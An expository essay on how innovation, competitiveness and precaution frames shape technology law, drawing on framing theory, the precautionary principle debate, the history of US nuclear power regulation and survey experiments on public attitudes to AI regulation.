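# Innovation, competitiveness and precaution: how framing shapes technology law, from gene splicing to AI safety

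## What the innovation, competitiveness and precaution frames claim

When a government proposes rules for a new technology, opponents commonly argue that the rules will prevent useful inventions or let a foreign rival pull ahead. Supporters argue that the public needs protection before serious harm occurs. Legislators have heard both arguments about genetic engineering, chemicals, medicines, personal data and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Researchers in political science and communication call these ways of presenting an issue *frames*, and study whether the frame that prevails in a debate changes the resulting law.

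The European Union's AI Act, proposed by the European Commission in 2021 and adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and places stricter duties on those used in fields such as employment, health care and education. Critics say these duties block innovation. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, describe the same duties as the foundation of innovation, because they give firms legal certainty and customers a reason to trust the product. Both sides can describe the Act accurately and still disagree about which of its consequences matter most.

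### Frames and framing contests

The most widely used definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem (Entman 1993, *Framing*). Entman listed four functions a frame can serve: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, making a moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. The Cold War frame in American news served all four. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side. Many frames serve only one or two of these functions.

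Other scholars use the word "frame" differently. Druckman (2001) found it in research on social movements, bargaining, juries, foreign policy and election campaigns, and observed that it usually lacks a precise definition. For technology law, a simple version of Entman's idea is enough. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others and so suggests what the problem is and how to remedy it.

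The distinction between equivalence framing and emphasis framing matters. In equivalence framing, a speaker restates the same fact in different words. Entman's example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the first program would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When told that 400 people would die under that program, 22 percent chose it. In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses a different consideration. For example, poll questions about AIDS drew majority support for patients' rights when they stressed civil liberties, and for mandatory testing when they stressed public health.

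Almost all arguments over technology law are emphasis frames. "This rule will drive away start-ups" and "this rule will prevent deaths" are separate statements, and both can be true of one bill. A legislator who changes position after hearing the second may have learned something relevant, so the change is harder to call manipulation than a reversal caused by describing the same outcome as 400 dead instead of 200 saved. But logically equal wordings can also carry information. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) cites research showing that a speaker who says two-thirds of voters favor a policy, rather than that a third oppose it, hints at their own opinion.

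Frames also shape debate by leaving options out. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Entman argued, American political leaders tacitly agreed to debate only two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, going to war soon or trying sanctions first. Negotiation fell outside the frame, so journalists did not treat it as news and few people came to support it. A technology debate can narrow in the same way, for instance to a choice between one bill and no rule at all.

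Politicians know this, so they compete over frames. In a framing contest, each side tries to make its own frame the one people use to judge a proposal. *Approaches to policy framing* (Dodge and Metze, 2024) reviews 68 articles from four policy journals and identifies one group of researchers who study how rivals use frames strategically and how one frame becomes more convincing than the others over time.

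### The innovation-penalty frame

People who use the innovation-penalty frame claim that a rule will lead to fewer useful inventions, fewer start-ups or less investment. The claim rests on a theory of how technology improves, which Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, reconstructed from the writings of critics of precaution. According to this theory, innovation proceeds by trial and error. Developers release a product, use reveals its faults, and developers or regulators correct the faults once there is sound evidence of them. As the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky put it, "Safety comes from use." On this view, a regulator who demands proof of safety before release prevents the trials that could have supplied it.

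The theory also assumes that regulation causes losses nobody sees. If a regulator keeps a product off the market, its benefits never appear in any statistic, and neither does evidence that its dangers were imaginary or easy to fix. Some critics go further and argue that excessive regulation causes deaths, because it slows innovation, which leaves societies poorer and less healthy.

In American debates, the best-known policy version of the innovation frame is "permissionless innovation", the title of a 2014 book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. He argues that people should be allowed to experiment with new technologies and business models by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Europe's "innovation principle" is milder. Under it, lawmakers considering a precautionary rule must also consider how the rule would affect innovation, but they can still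 adopt it. The European Risk Forum, a business-backed think tank in Brussels, promoted the principle from 2013 with support from the heads of large companies. Environmental and consumer groups suspected that it was meant to weaken precaution, since it adds a hurdle only for precautionary rules.

The theory depends on errors being small enough, and reversible enough, to learn from. The world learned the dangers of the drug thalidomide by trial and error, but only after more than 10,000 babies had been born with severe physical abnormalities. Eguiluz and colleagues argue for early regulation by citing a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, changing course is easy but nobody can foresee the need for it. By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. The dilemma also supports the other side, because lawmakers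 who cannot foresee the harm may well write a rule against the wrong one.

### The competitiveness frame

The competitiveness frame concerns relative position. Its claim is that a rule will make a country or its firms fall behind rivals abroad. Unlike the innovation-penalty frame, it would make no sense in a world with only one country. A rule could hurt a country's competitiveness by moving some inventions elsewhere, even if the world's total number of inventions stayed the same. A costly rule that every rival also adopts does not damage anyone's competitive position.

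The competitiveness argument holds only if the rule burdens domestic firms more than foreign ones, which depends on how the rule is drafted. Foreign sellers must comply too if a law covers every product sold in a market, whereas a law that covers only products developed there gives firms a reason to move development elsewhere. Rivals must also be able to use the delay, and a competitor that lacks money, skilled staff or equipment gains little from a few extra months.

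The "race" version of the frame names China as the rival and raises the stakes from market share to national power. It also requires the speaker to believe that whoever leads will gain a lasting advantage, that China will not slow down if others do, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", combines this version with the innovation-penalty frame; Eguiluz and colleagues quote its warning against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy. The race version never settles a debate about a bill by itself, because someone who accepts every premise about China can still reject the conclusion if the particular rule costs leading firms very little.

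Supporters of regulation also use the competitiveness frame. Eguiluz and colleagues list "ethical competitiveness" among the advantages of European rules, on the theory that trustworthy products will sell better.

### The precaution frame

The precaution frame holds that serious possible harm justifies rules before anyone has proved the harm. Its supporters argue that conclusive evidence often comes late, sometimes only through the injury itself, and that acting on good indications is cheaper than waiting. Their standard examples are historical cases like those in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 European Environment Agency study of hazards such as asbestos, tobacco and mad cow disease, on which governments failed to act until long after the danger was widely known.

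The legal form of the precaution frame is the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traced it to German environmental policy of the 1970s and counted variations of it in at least fourteen international documents. The best known is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which 172 countries, including the United States, adopted in 1992. They agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they would not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

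Lawyers call this a weak version. It removes one excuse for inaction but requires no specific action, and it keeps a cost test. Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, considers it a sensible truism. Strong versions add a duty to act and shift the burden of proof. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists said that precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity threatens health or the environment, and that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

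Between these two there is a good deal of room. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein follows, separated four principles:

- Uncertainty should not preclude regulation (close to the Rio wording).
- Regulators should add a margin of safety below the level at which harm appears.
- Anyone whose activity might do substantial harm should use the best available technology, unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
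- Regulators should prohibit such an activity altogether, unless its proponents can show the same.

Sunstein suggests one more, under which people who expose others to an uncertain risk must disclose what they know about it. In debates over bills, supporters can call a law precautionary whether it makes a company publish its safety plans or bans its product, but an objection to the ban may not apply to the disclosure duty.

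The best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle is Sunstein's, which differs from the usual complaint about cost. Sunstein argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all" because it forbids every course open to a government, including regulating and doing nothing. A regulator that must act against any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost, must also act against the risks of its own precautions. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones, so some people die waiting. A ban on genetically modified food removes an uncertain danger, and perhaps also a source of cheaper and healthier food for poor countries. Giving up nuclear power can mean burning more coal.

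The Clinton administration proposed cutting the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of over $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives saved ranged from about five a year to more than a hundred. Precaution seems to favor the lower limit, but that limit could also increase some people's exposure. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and send people to private wells with far more arsenic in them. According to Sunstein, the precautionary principle still seems to give guidance because people look at only some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they assume that nature is benign.

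In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011), the law professor Noah Sachs argues that Sunstein attacked a position hardly anyone holds, that every possible risk should be regulated on speculative evidence. Sachs's strong version applies only to serious threats. It creates a presumption in favor of regulation, which the activity's proponent can overcome by showing that the risk is acceptable, and a legislature may define "acceptable" by comparing costs and benefits. American law already contains such regimes. Drug makers must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before it can be sold, pesticides need similar approval, and large industrial plants need air permits. The United States has kept a highly inventive pharmaceutical industry under its drug approval system.

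The examples show that a strongly precautionary law can work. They are a weaker answer to the drug-lag point, because people may still die waiting for a working system to approve a drug, and the industry's success does not show how many. I think Sachs has shown that legislators can choose which risk to guard against and then write a workable rule. Sachs concedes that the details come from legislation and that the principle does not suit every risk. Sunstein's objection still holds in the narrower sense that the principle cannot choose the risk for legislators.

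Todt and Luján answer the separate charge that precaution stifles invention by arguing that it does not have to reduce innovation overall. They grant that precautionary rules may block particular innovations, but say the rules can also steer developers toward products with fewer uncertainties and prompt better testing methods.

### Patchwork, capture and the "false choice" reply

Two further frames are about who regulates and who gains. In the patchwork frame, which is common in federal countries, differing state rules burden firms and should be replaced by one national rule. The usual remedy is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The argument is strongest when state rules conflict, so that a firm cannot obey them all with one product. It is weaker when they differ only in strictness, because the firm can then meet the strictest. It also matters whether a national standard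 replaces the state laws, since a legislator who wants one national rule may still vote against a bill that overrides state laws without setting one.

In the capture frame, a rule serves the large firms that support it by shutting out smaller ones. The economist George Stigler made the classic case in 1971, arguing that industries often seek out regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Rules can shut out smaller firms because a compliance department costs roughly the same whether a firm has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Support from a big company is poor evidence of capture, however, because the company may back a mild rule to head off a harsher one, or may already do what the rule requires. Whether the rule exempts small firms is better evidence. Precaution can serve private interests too. Sunstein's example is European farmers, who invoke it to keep out American competitors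 that rely more on genetically modified crops.

Supporters of regulation often reply that there is no trade-off. Eguiluz and colleagues call the opposition of regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy" and cite aviation. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada faced a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each departure; in recent years the figure for the United States and the EU has been about 1 in 29 million. Over the same decades, safety rules tightened and flying became a mass industry. But aircraft and engines also improved, so the comparison cannot show how much of the safety gain came from regulation or what would have happened under lighter rules. Eguiluz and colleagues also treat "innovation" as a synonym for *responsible* innovation, and good regulation can hardly conflict with innovation in that sense, even if it harms start-ups.

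### True, false and untestable frames

An argument can be called a frame whether or not it is correct, because every argument about a bill stresses something. The claim that a rule will drive investment abroad, for example, may be accurate, exaggerated or wrong. A frame can also prevail or fail regardless of whether it is true.

Some claims made within these frames can be checked. Economists can count patents, start-ups and investment before and after a rule, and the results vary by rule and industry. Other claims are hard to check because nobody can observe the inventions or disasters that a rule prevented. If a government regulates and no harm follows, supporters can conclude that the rule worked, and opponents that there was never any danger. Some disagreements would remain even if all the facts were known, such as how many delayed medicines are worth one avoided poisoning.

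### What it means for a frame to shape a law

A frame can win a debate without shaping the law. Saying that a frame shaped a law means that the law would have been different if the framing contest had gone another way, with the same votes, interests, money and events. A frame might decide whether a bill passes, or it might only change the bill's threshold, delay its start date or remove its penalties.

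When a governor vetoes a bill and cites innovation, the frame may have persuaded the governor. Or the governor may have already decided, because of donors or a wish to avoid a fight, and picked the most respectable reason available. Or the lobbying camp with more money and members may have won both the argument and the vote, so that its resources explain both the frame's success and the bill's defeat. Entman came close to this last view when he called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power". Dodge and Metze found the field divided over a related question, whether frames influence policies or policies are themselves manifestations of framing.

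The public record looks much the same in each of these cases, so an investigator cannot distinguish them by quoting the winning side. The investigator needs evidence in which the frame varies and other conditions stay the same, such as an experiment that randomly assigns arguments or a pair of similar bills argued in different terms. Without such evidence, private records can help if they show what a legislator intended before hearing the argument and what changed afterwards.

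## How a frame could change a law

Researchers have described several ways an argument can get from a speech into a statute, and an investigator should look for different evidence of each. An argument can make legislators care more about one consequence of a bill than another. It can change how the public understands a technology, which draws in new decision-makers. It can keep an alliance together until the vote. Politicians can also use it to explain a decision they had already made for other reasons, in which case it may not have changed the law at all.

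### How much each consideration counts

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave the most exact account in *Framing Theory* (2007). They treat a person's attitude toward a proposal as a weighted sum:

attitude = Σ (weight × value)

The value is how good or bad the person thinks the proposal is in one respect, such as its effect on safety. The weight is how much that respect matters to the person when judging the proposal, and the weights add up to 1. Speakers try to change the values by giving new information about the proposal's effects, and the weights by framing it.

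A hypothetical legislator must vote on a bill that requires safety tests. On a scale from −10 to +10, the legislator scores the bill's effects as +6 for safety, −4 for lost innovation and −5 for falling behind foreign rivals.

| Frames the legislator has heard | Weight on safety (+6) | Weight on lost innovation (−4) | Weight on falling behind (−5) | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +1.8 |
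| Innovation-penalty frame | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| Innovation-penalty and precaution frames | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.8 |

Before the debate the sum is 3.6 − 0.8 − 1.0 = +1.8, so the legislator favors the bill. A speech about lost inventions lowers the sum to −1.3 without changing the legislator's beliefs about the bill's effects. A reply about the danger of waiting shifts enough weight back to safety that the legislator supports the bill again, but less firmly.

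Persuading this legislator with facts alone would be much harder. At the original weights, each point on innovation moves the total by only 0.2, so opponents would have to push the innovation score below −13, which is lower than the scale goes.

Legislators who see only small costs in the bill are likely to resist the innovation-penalty frame. One who scored those costs at −1 for innovation and −1 for falling behind would still favor the bill at +1.1 after hearing the frame. Chong and Druckman hold that a frame works only on considerations a person already has in memory and finds relevant. Because a vote is yes or no, a legislator whose score drops from +5 to +2 still votes for the bill. A shift in weights changes the law only when enough legislators, or a governor with a veto, have scores near zero.

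The model's weakness is that nobody can observe the weights directly, and a researcher who infers them from a vote can make the formula fit any vote. To test the model, researchers have to measure how much importance people give each value separately from what they believe the bill would do. If the model is right, people who hear the innovation-penalty frame will rank innovation higher without changing their forecasts of the bill's effects, and people who hear both sides will shift less than people who hear only one. Experimenters have tested these ideas on citizens and, less often, on legislators.

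### Policy image and venue

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study long-term American policymaking, proposed a way for a frame to change a law without any decision-maker changing their mind. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their later book, they asked how industries as powerful as nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco could lose. They argued that an industry's power rests partly on its policy image, which is how the public generally understands what it does, and partly on the venue that has authority over it.

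A government cannot attend to everything at once, so it hands most issues to small groups of specialists. Baumgartner and Jones call such a group a policy monopoly when one interest dominates it. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that a policy monopoly needs both an institution in charge and a simple, attractive idea that justifies leaving it in charge. Cairney (2011) adds in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that insiders protect themselves by presenting their subject as dull or technical, so outsiders see no reason to join in.

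A new image of a technology gives outsiders a reason to get involved. Once people see the technology as a health hazard, a health committee has grounds to hold hearings on it, where before only an industry committee did. Those hearings produce more news about the hazard, which draws in other committees, courts and agencies. Baumgartner and Jones call this positive feedback. The members of the original committee may lose control of the outcome without changing their views.

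Their main example is nuclear power in the United States. In 1946 Congress put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of atomic energy, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to run reactors under license. The commission both licensed and promoted the industry. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy promoted it too, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents. Baumgartner and Jones recall that Americans in 1955 expected electricity "too cheap to meter". After the main decision was made, public attention declined and specialists worked out the details.

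From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local residents and some nuclear scientists used the public hearings on reactor licenses to raise doubts about safety. By the 1970s critical articles had begun to outnumber favorable ones, and more congressional committees took up the subject. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the commission had to independently weigh each plant's environmental costs against its benefits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing, later counted more than a hundred environmental statements prepared since that ruling and noted that a growing number of states were taking part in plant reviews.

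States and cities also limited where companies could build reactors, though *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1979) describes federal courts striking down laws in California and New York City. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee, and the policy writer Roger Pielke finds no formal proposal since then for a nuclear successor. American utilities had already stopped ordering new reactors by the time of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

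The order of events fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler economic explanation. Between 1972 and 1982 construction costs rose and demand for electricity weakened, and either would have discouraged a utility from building. The two explanations are hard to separate because the new image encouraged stricter safety rules, which were one source of the higher costs.

Baumgartner and colleagues have the same difficulty explaining American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They say it is impossible to tell which of the three was the primary cause.

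Baumgartner and Jones may have picked issues that happened to change suddenly. Cairney reports that they later looked at federal budgets. Among roughly 3,300 annual changes in spending categories, 75 were increases of more than 160 percent, compared with the 15 to 20 extreme cases expected under a bell curve. Most of the other changes were tiny. So sudden leaps are a general feature of American policy. But budget figures contain no arguments, so they cannot show that a change of image set off the leaps.

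*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, published in 1989 by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, is the classic study of how the press framed nuclear power. They followed television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 onward. Early coverage presented nuclear power as progress, with hardly any competing interpretation. Later coverage also presented it as a runaway technology, a poor investment or an industry that had escaped public control. Public support had started to fall before the Three Mile Island accident, and it recovered somewhat once the burst of publicity that followed had died down.

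Gamson and Modigliani treated media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems that influence each other, and did not claim that the media caused these movements. Braun, in *Between representation and narration*, summarizes Gamson's wider view that media coverage represses some interpretations of an issue but also gives social movements a place to challenge the dominant one.

If the image and venue route is real, the tone of coverage should change first. A body with different members or a different mission should then claim authority over the issue, and the law should change in that body or under pressure from it. Advocates who understand this will look for a sympathetic venue, as the European Commission's departments and their allies did when they disputed who should write the rules on biotechnology. If the same committee, with the same members, reversed the policy before outsiders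 got involved, that would be evidence against the theory.

### Frames that hold a coalition together

The political scientist Janet Weiss, quoted in Dodge and Metze's review, called frames "weapons of advocacy and consensus". A broad frame can build consensus even if it converts no opponents, because it lets groups with different interests work for the same bill without first settling their differences.

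The postwar image of nuclear power could appeal to groups with different interests, such as trade unions and clean-air campaigners. According to Cairney, that image combined lower bills, independence from imported oil, jobs, cleaner air and the economic benefits of a new technology. Later, the word "safety" similarly appealed to different opponents, including neighbors worried about one plant and scientists worried about reactor design in general.

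Braun describes research on the European Union in which scholars of the single market, electricity and defense procurement argued that framing matters most when governments are unsure what the problem is or which institution should handle it. They also argued that pressure from the most powerful participants could not by itself explain the agreements that followed.

If frames work this way, their effect should show in who joins a coalition and who stays. Members should give different reasons in private while using the same words in public, and the coalition should run into trouble when drafting the law forces a choice. The patchwork frame is an obvious candidate because it can unite firms that want one strict national rule with firms that want no rule, but only until someone has to draft the national rule.

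Groups that gain from the same bill may cooperate however they describe it, so their alliance alone doesn't show that the frame mattered. Better evidence would be a case in which such an alliance broke up after its common frame failed, even though the groups' interests had not changed.

### Public reasons for a decision already taken

A politician may cite innovation to defend a position already taken for other reasons. One sign of this is that the stated reasons change while the position does not. Another is that the politician still opposes a bill after its sponsors remove the feature he or she complained about. If an opponent who objected to the burden on start-ups still votes no after the sponsors exempt them, that burden was probably not the reason.

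The stated purpose of a law can determine whether it survives in court, even if that purpose is not the real one. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Federal law leaves radiation safety to the federal government, and a federal court struck down the ban in 1979. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because California said its purpose was economic, since a plant could become ruinously expensive to run without a way to dispose of its waste. The Court declined to search for the legislature's true motive, but made clear that a ban based on safety would have been invalid.

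### Rival explanations

Each of these routes competes with explanations that need no frame.

| Rival explanation | How it could look like a successful frame | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The side with more lobbyists also repeats its argument more often. | Outcomes follow resources even when the richer side changes its argument. |
| Advantage of the status quo | Most bills fail, so most arguments against bills seem to work. | Similar bills fail just as often when opponents argue something else. |
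| Veto points | One committee chair, chamber or governor can stop a bill that most legislators favor. | Bills that meet the same arguments pass wherever fewer people can block them. |
| Focusing events | An accident moves opinion just as advocates change their message. | Support shifts on the date of the event, even where few people heard the new message. |
| Changes in the bill | Legislators respond to an amendment, and observers credit the argument. | Positions move when the text changes and stay put when only the rhetoric does. |

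The influence of money is the hardest to separate from that of framing, partly because groups' arguments follow their interests. Farmers' groups talk about farming and environmental groups about the environment. A case in which each side keeps the same resources but changes its argument is far more informative than another case in which the richer side wins. If the outcome changes with the argument, money may still have paid for the chance to be heard, but it did not decide the outcome alone.

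Bills can fail by default, so counting defeats can overstate the effect of warning about innovation. Suppose 90 of every 100 bills on a subject would fail whatever anyone said about them. Opponents who warned about innovation every time could claim 90 victories even if the warning had no effect. A better test is to compare these bills with similar ones that drew a different objection, or hardly any.

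According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the veto points created by federalism and the separation of powers block most proposals, but they also give a campaign that fails in one place somewhere else to try. Getting onto the agenda is necessary for a large change but does not guarantee one. Cairney notes that coordination is easier early in the process, so a committee can take up a new subject more easily than a government can move its budget. Frames should therefore have a more visible effect on hearings than on statutes, and an investigator who looks only at hearings will overestimate their influence.

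Focusing events such as accidents do not change laws on their own, and they seem to matter most where critics already have an explanation ready. In 1966 part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Gamson and Modigliani point out that the accident received very little coverage, at a time when the press still treated nuclear power as progress. That climate had changed by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, which became a national crisis. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* compares how countries responded to the same nuclear shocks and concludes that the differences make sense only in light of each nation's history and culture. France kept building, and by 2000 nuclear plants supplied more than 75 percent of its electricity, compared with no more than 20 percent in the United States.

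An investigator can easily miss a change in the bill itself, because the title and the sponsors stay the same. After the innovation-penalty speech, the invented legislator's total was −1.3. The sponsors now exempt small firms and extend the rule to foreign sellers, which makes the bill somewhat weaker on safety. The legislator's scores become +5 for safety, −1 for innovation and −3 for falling behind. With the weights unchanged, the total is 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.9 = +0.2, and the legislator votes yes. Anyone who counted only the vote would conclude that the innovation-penalty frame had failed, although it had led the sponsors to rewrite part of the law. To detect this, an investigator needs each dated draft and a record of each legislator's position when it appeared.

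## Experiments with citizens and legislators

Experiments can separate the effect of an argument from the effects of the money and votes behind it. When researchers randomly assign people to hear different arguments about the same proposal, any later difference in average opinion comes from the arguments or from chance. Researchers have done this many times with citizens in surveys. Experiments on sitting legislators are much rarer, and most vary who supplies information while keeping the frame the same.

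### When both sides speak

Chong and Druckman's weighted-sum model implies that people who hear both sides will shift less than people who hear one. They tested this on adults and college students in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). One topic was a proposal to limit urban growth. Some participants read that it would protect open space, others that it would have economic costs. Chong and Druckman classed these arguments as strong because people in an earlier test had rated them persuasive. They also tried weaker arguments, such as that voters were not competent to decide the matter.

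A strong argument moved opinion when people heard it alone, but strong arguments from both sides roughly canceled out. Repeating a weak argument did little, and a weak argument could backfire when people also heard a strong one against it. If the same holds for technology bills, opponents cannot win just by mentioning innovation more often than supporters mention safety.

Real campaigns are often less balanced than the experiment. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied ballot measures on growth and conservation in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona, and argued that voters in such campaigns may hear mainly one side. Even in a contested campaign, a side with more money and better organization can shift opinion.

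The effect of opposing messages also depends on when people receive them. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman gave people opposing messages about urban growth and about the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001. Messages that arrived together neutralized each other. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message kept the opinion they had formed and discounted what came later.

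A burst of advertising just before a vote might therefore sway an inattentive public. If legislators behave like the careful participants, it should have less effect on a committee member who has spent months on the bill.

### Facts and unfamiliar technologies

In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), Druckman and the political scientist Toby Bolsen studied opinions about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, microscopic cylinders of carbon that few people had heard of. The arguments about nanotubes resembled the innovation and precaution frames. One focused on the tubes' potential benefits for the cost and supply of energy, the other on their unknown long-term effects on health.

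Some versions of an argument cited a scientific finding, and others made the same point without one. Citing the finding made the argument only slightly more persuasive. Knowledge of the facts also had no more influence on opinion than background factors such as people's values. This doesn't mean that people ignore evidence, since readers may assume that a plausible claim about health is based on research even when none is cited.

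Druckman and Bolsen also found that people who had already formed a clear opinion interpreted new facts in a way that favored it. If the effect of a new message depends on how firmly people hold their first opinion, this is consistent with the finding that the latest message counts most. A loosely held opinion would fade, so the latest message would sway the person, while someone with a firm opinion would interpret that message to fit it.

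### Articles about AI

Reading one sentence about AI's benefits or dangers does little to change support for developing it. American researchers had some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and had others read that it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who read neither sentence, 59 percent among those who read the hopeful one and 55 percent among those who read the warning.

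Longer texts have stronger effects. In May 2024 another team surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave some of them a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described how AI would improve medicine, work, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects but focused on the risks, such as students who never learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI. The articles strongly influenced what people expected from AI and whether they wanted its development to continue. But each participant read one article at most, so the experiment did not test competition between frames, which Chong and Druckman found to matter.

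*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026) reports two German experiments, with 862 and 868 participants, that presented AI either as progress or as a risk. The progress version raised trust in AI. Trust in a source of information is not the same as a position on a bill, though.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked about regulation. They recruited American adults through the survey platform Prolific and kept 2,142 after removing inattentive respondents. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each group saw the claim attributed to scientists and half saw it attributed to the news. A control group read nothing. Everyone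 then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100.

| Question | Change after the positive text | Change after the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidize AI-run heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The texts moved support for regulation about a fifth as far as they moved beliefs about the environment. The weights model would predict something like this, because the environment is only one of the things people consider when they judge a rule. Support for stricter rules was about +42 in the control group, +37 after the positive text and +47 after the negative one, so the average participant favored regulation in every condition.

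Even the 5.4-point rise would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in an ordinary two-sided test. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of each effect in advance and used one-sided tests, which make it easier to call a result significant.

A simple explanation for the larger effect on subsidies is that the positive text was about energy use in buildings and the subsidy was for equipment that reduces it. An argument seems to have more effect when the policy closely matches its subject. A general warning about AI may therefore do little to build support for a bill whose main provision is, say, a reporting deadline.

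Participants mostly reacted the same way whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist. They read it once and answered immediately, and the researchers did not question them again weeks later. Because Chong and Druckman saw effects fade quickly, these figures are better read as the immediate effect of one article than as the effect of a campaign.

### A choice between safety and innovation

The effect of an argument depends partly on what people want before they hear it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured this in the largest of the AI experiments described here. In December 2025 the firm Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults for them in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Quotas for age, gender and education brought each sample closer to the national population.

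Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Here the packages were invented proposals for regulating AI. Each had three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- its author, either government authorities or technology firms
- its reach, either national or international

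Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the proposals' features at random, so they could isolate the effect of any one feature by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

Changing the purpose from innovation to safety raised a proposal's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points, from roughly 44 to 56 percent. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal beat the innovation proposal about 60 percent of the time.

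People also preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large as the preference for safety. The preference for safety was about the same for workplaces, policing and warfare, and did not depend on whether people leaned left or right. It was stronger among those who saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences were unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly.

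A proposal's position on the screen affected choices almost as much as its purpose did. Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8 percent of the time, which suggests that many chose without much thought. The order effect does not distort the estimate, because safety appeared equally often in both positions. About 39 percent of respondents also failed an attention check that told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

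The gap between safety and innovation was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, narrower in Brazil and South Africa, and narrower still in India. In China it was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, against a threshold of 0.05). It became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights that correct for underrepresented groups. The Chinese public probably has a weak preference for safety, and nothing in the data suggests that it prefers innovation.

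Elite respondents, meaning those with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. They also more strongly favored having governments write the rules. Most legislators resemble this group more than they resemble the average citizen, so the innovation argument may persuade legislators more easily than voters. This inference is tentative because Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey legislators and did not preregister the elite comparison.

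Lundgren and Tallberg measured opinion before a campaign had tried to change it. They varied the content of the proposals, and nobody argued for or against any of them. Before each set of choices, all respondents read the same short account of AI's benefits and risks in that field. In a real campaign, opponents of a safety bill argue that it would protect nobody, drive laboratories abroad or help China, and seldom say that they value innovation more than people's safety. Supporters then reply. To learn how those exchanges affect opinion, a researcher would have to show everyone the same bill and vary the arguments.

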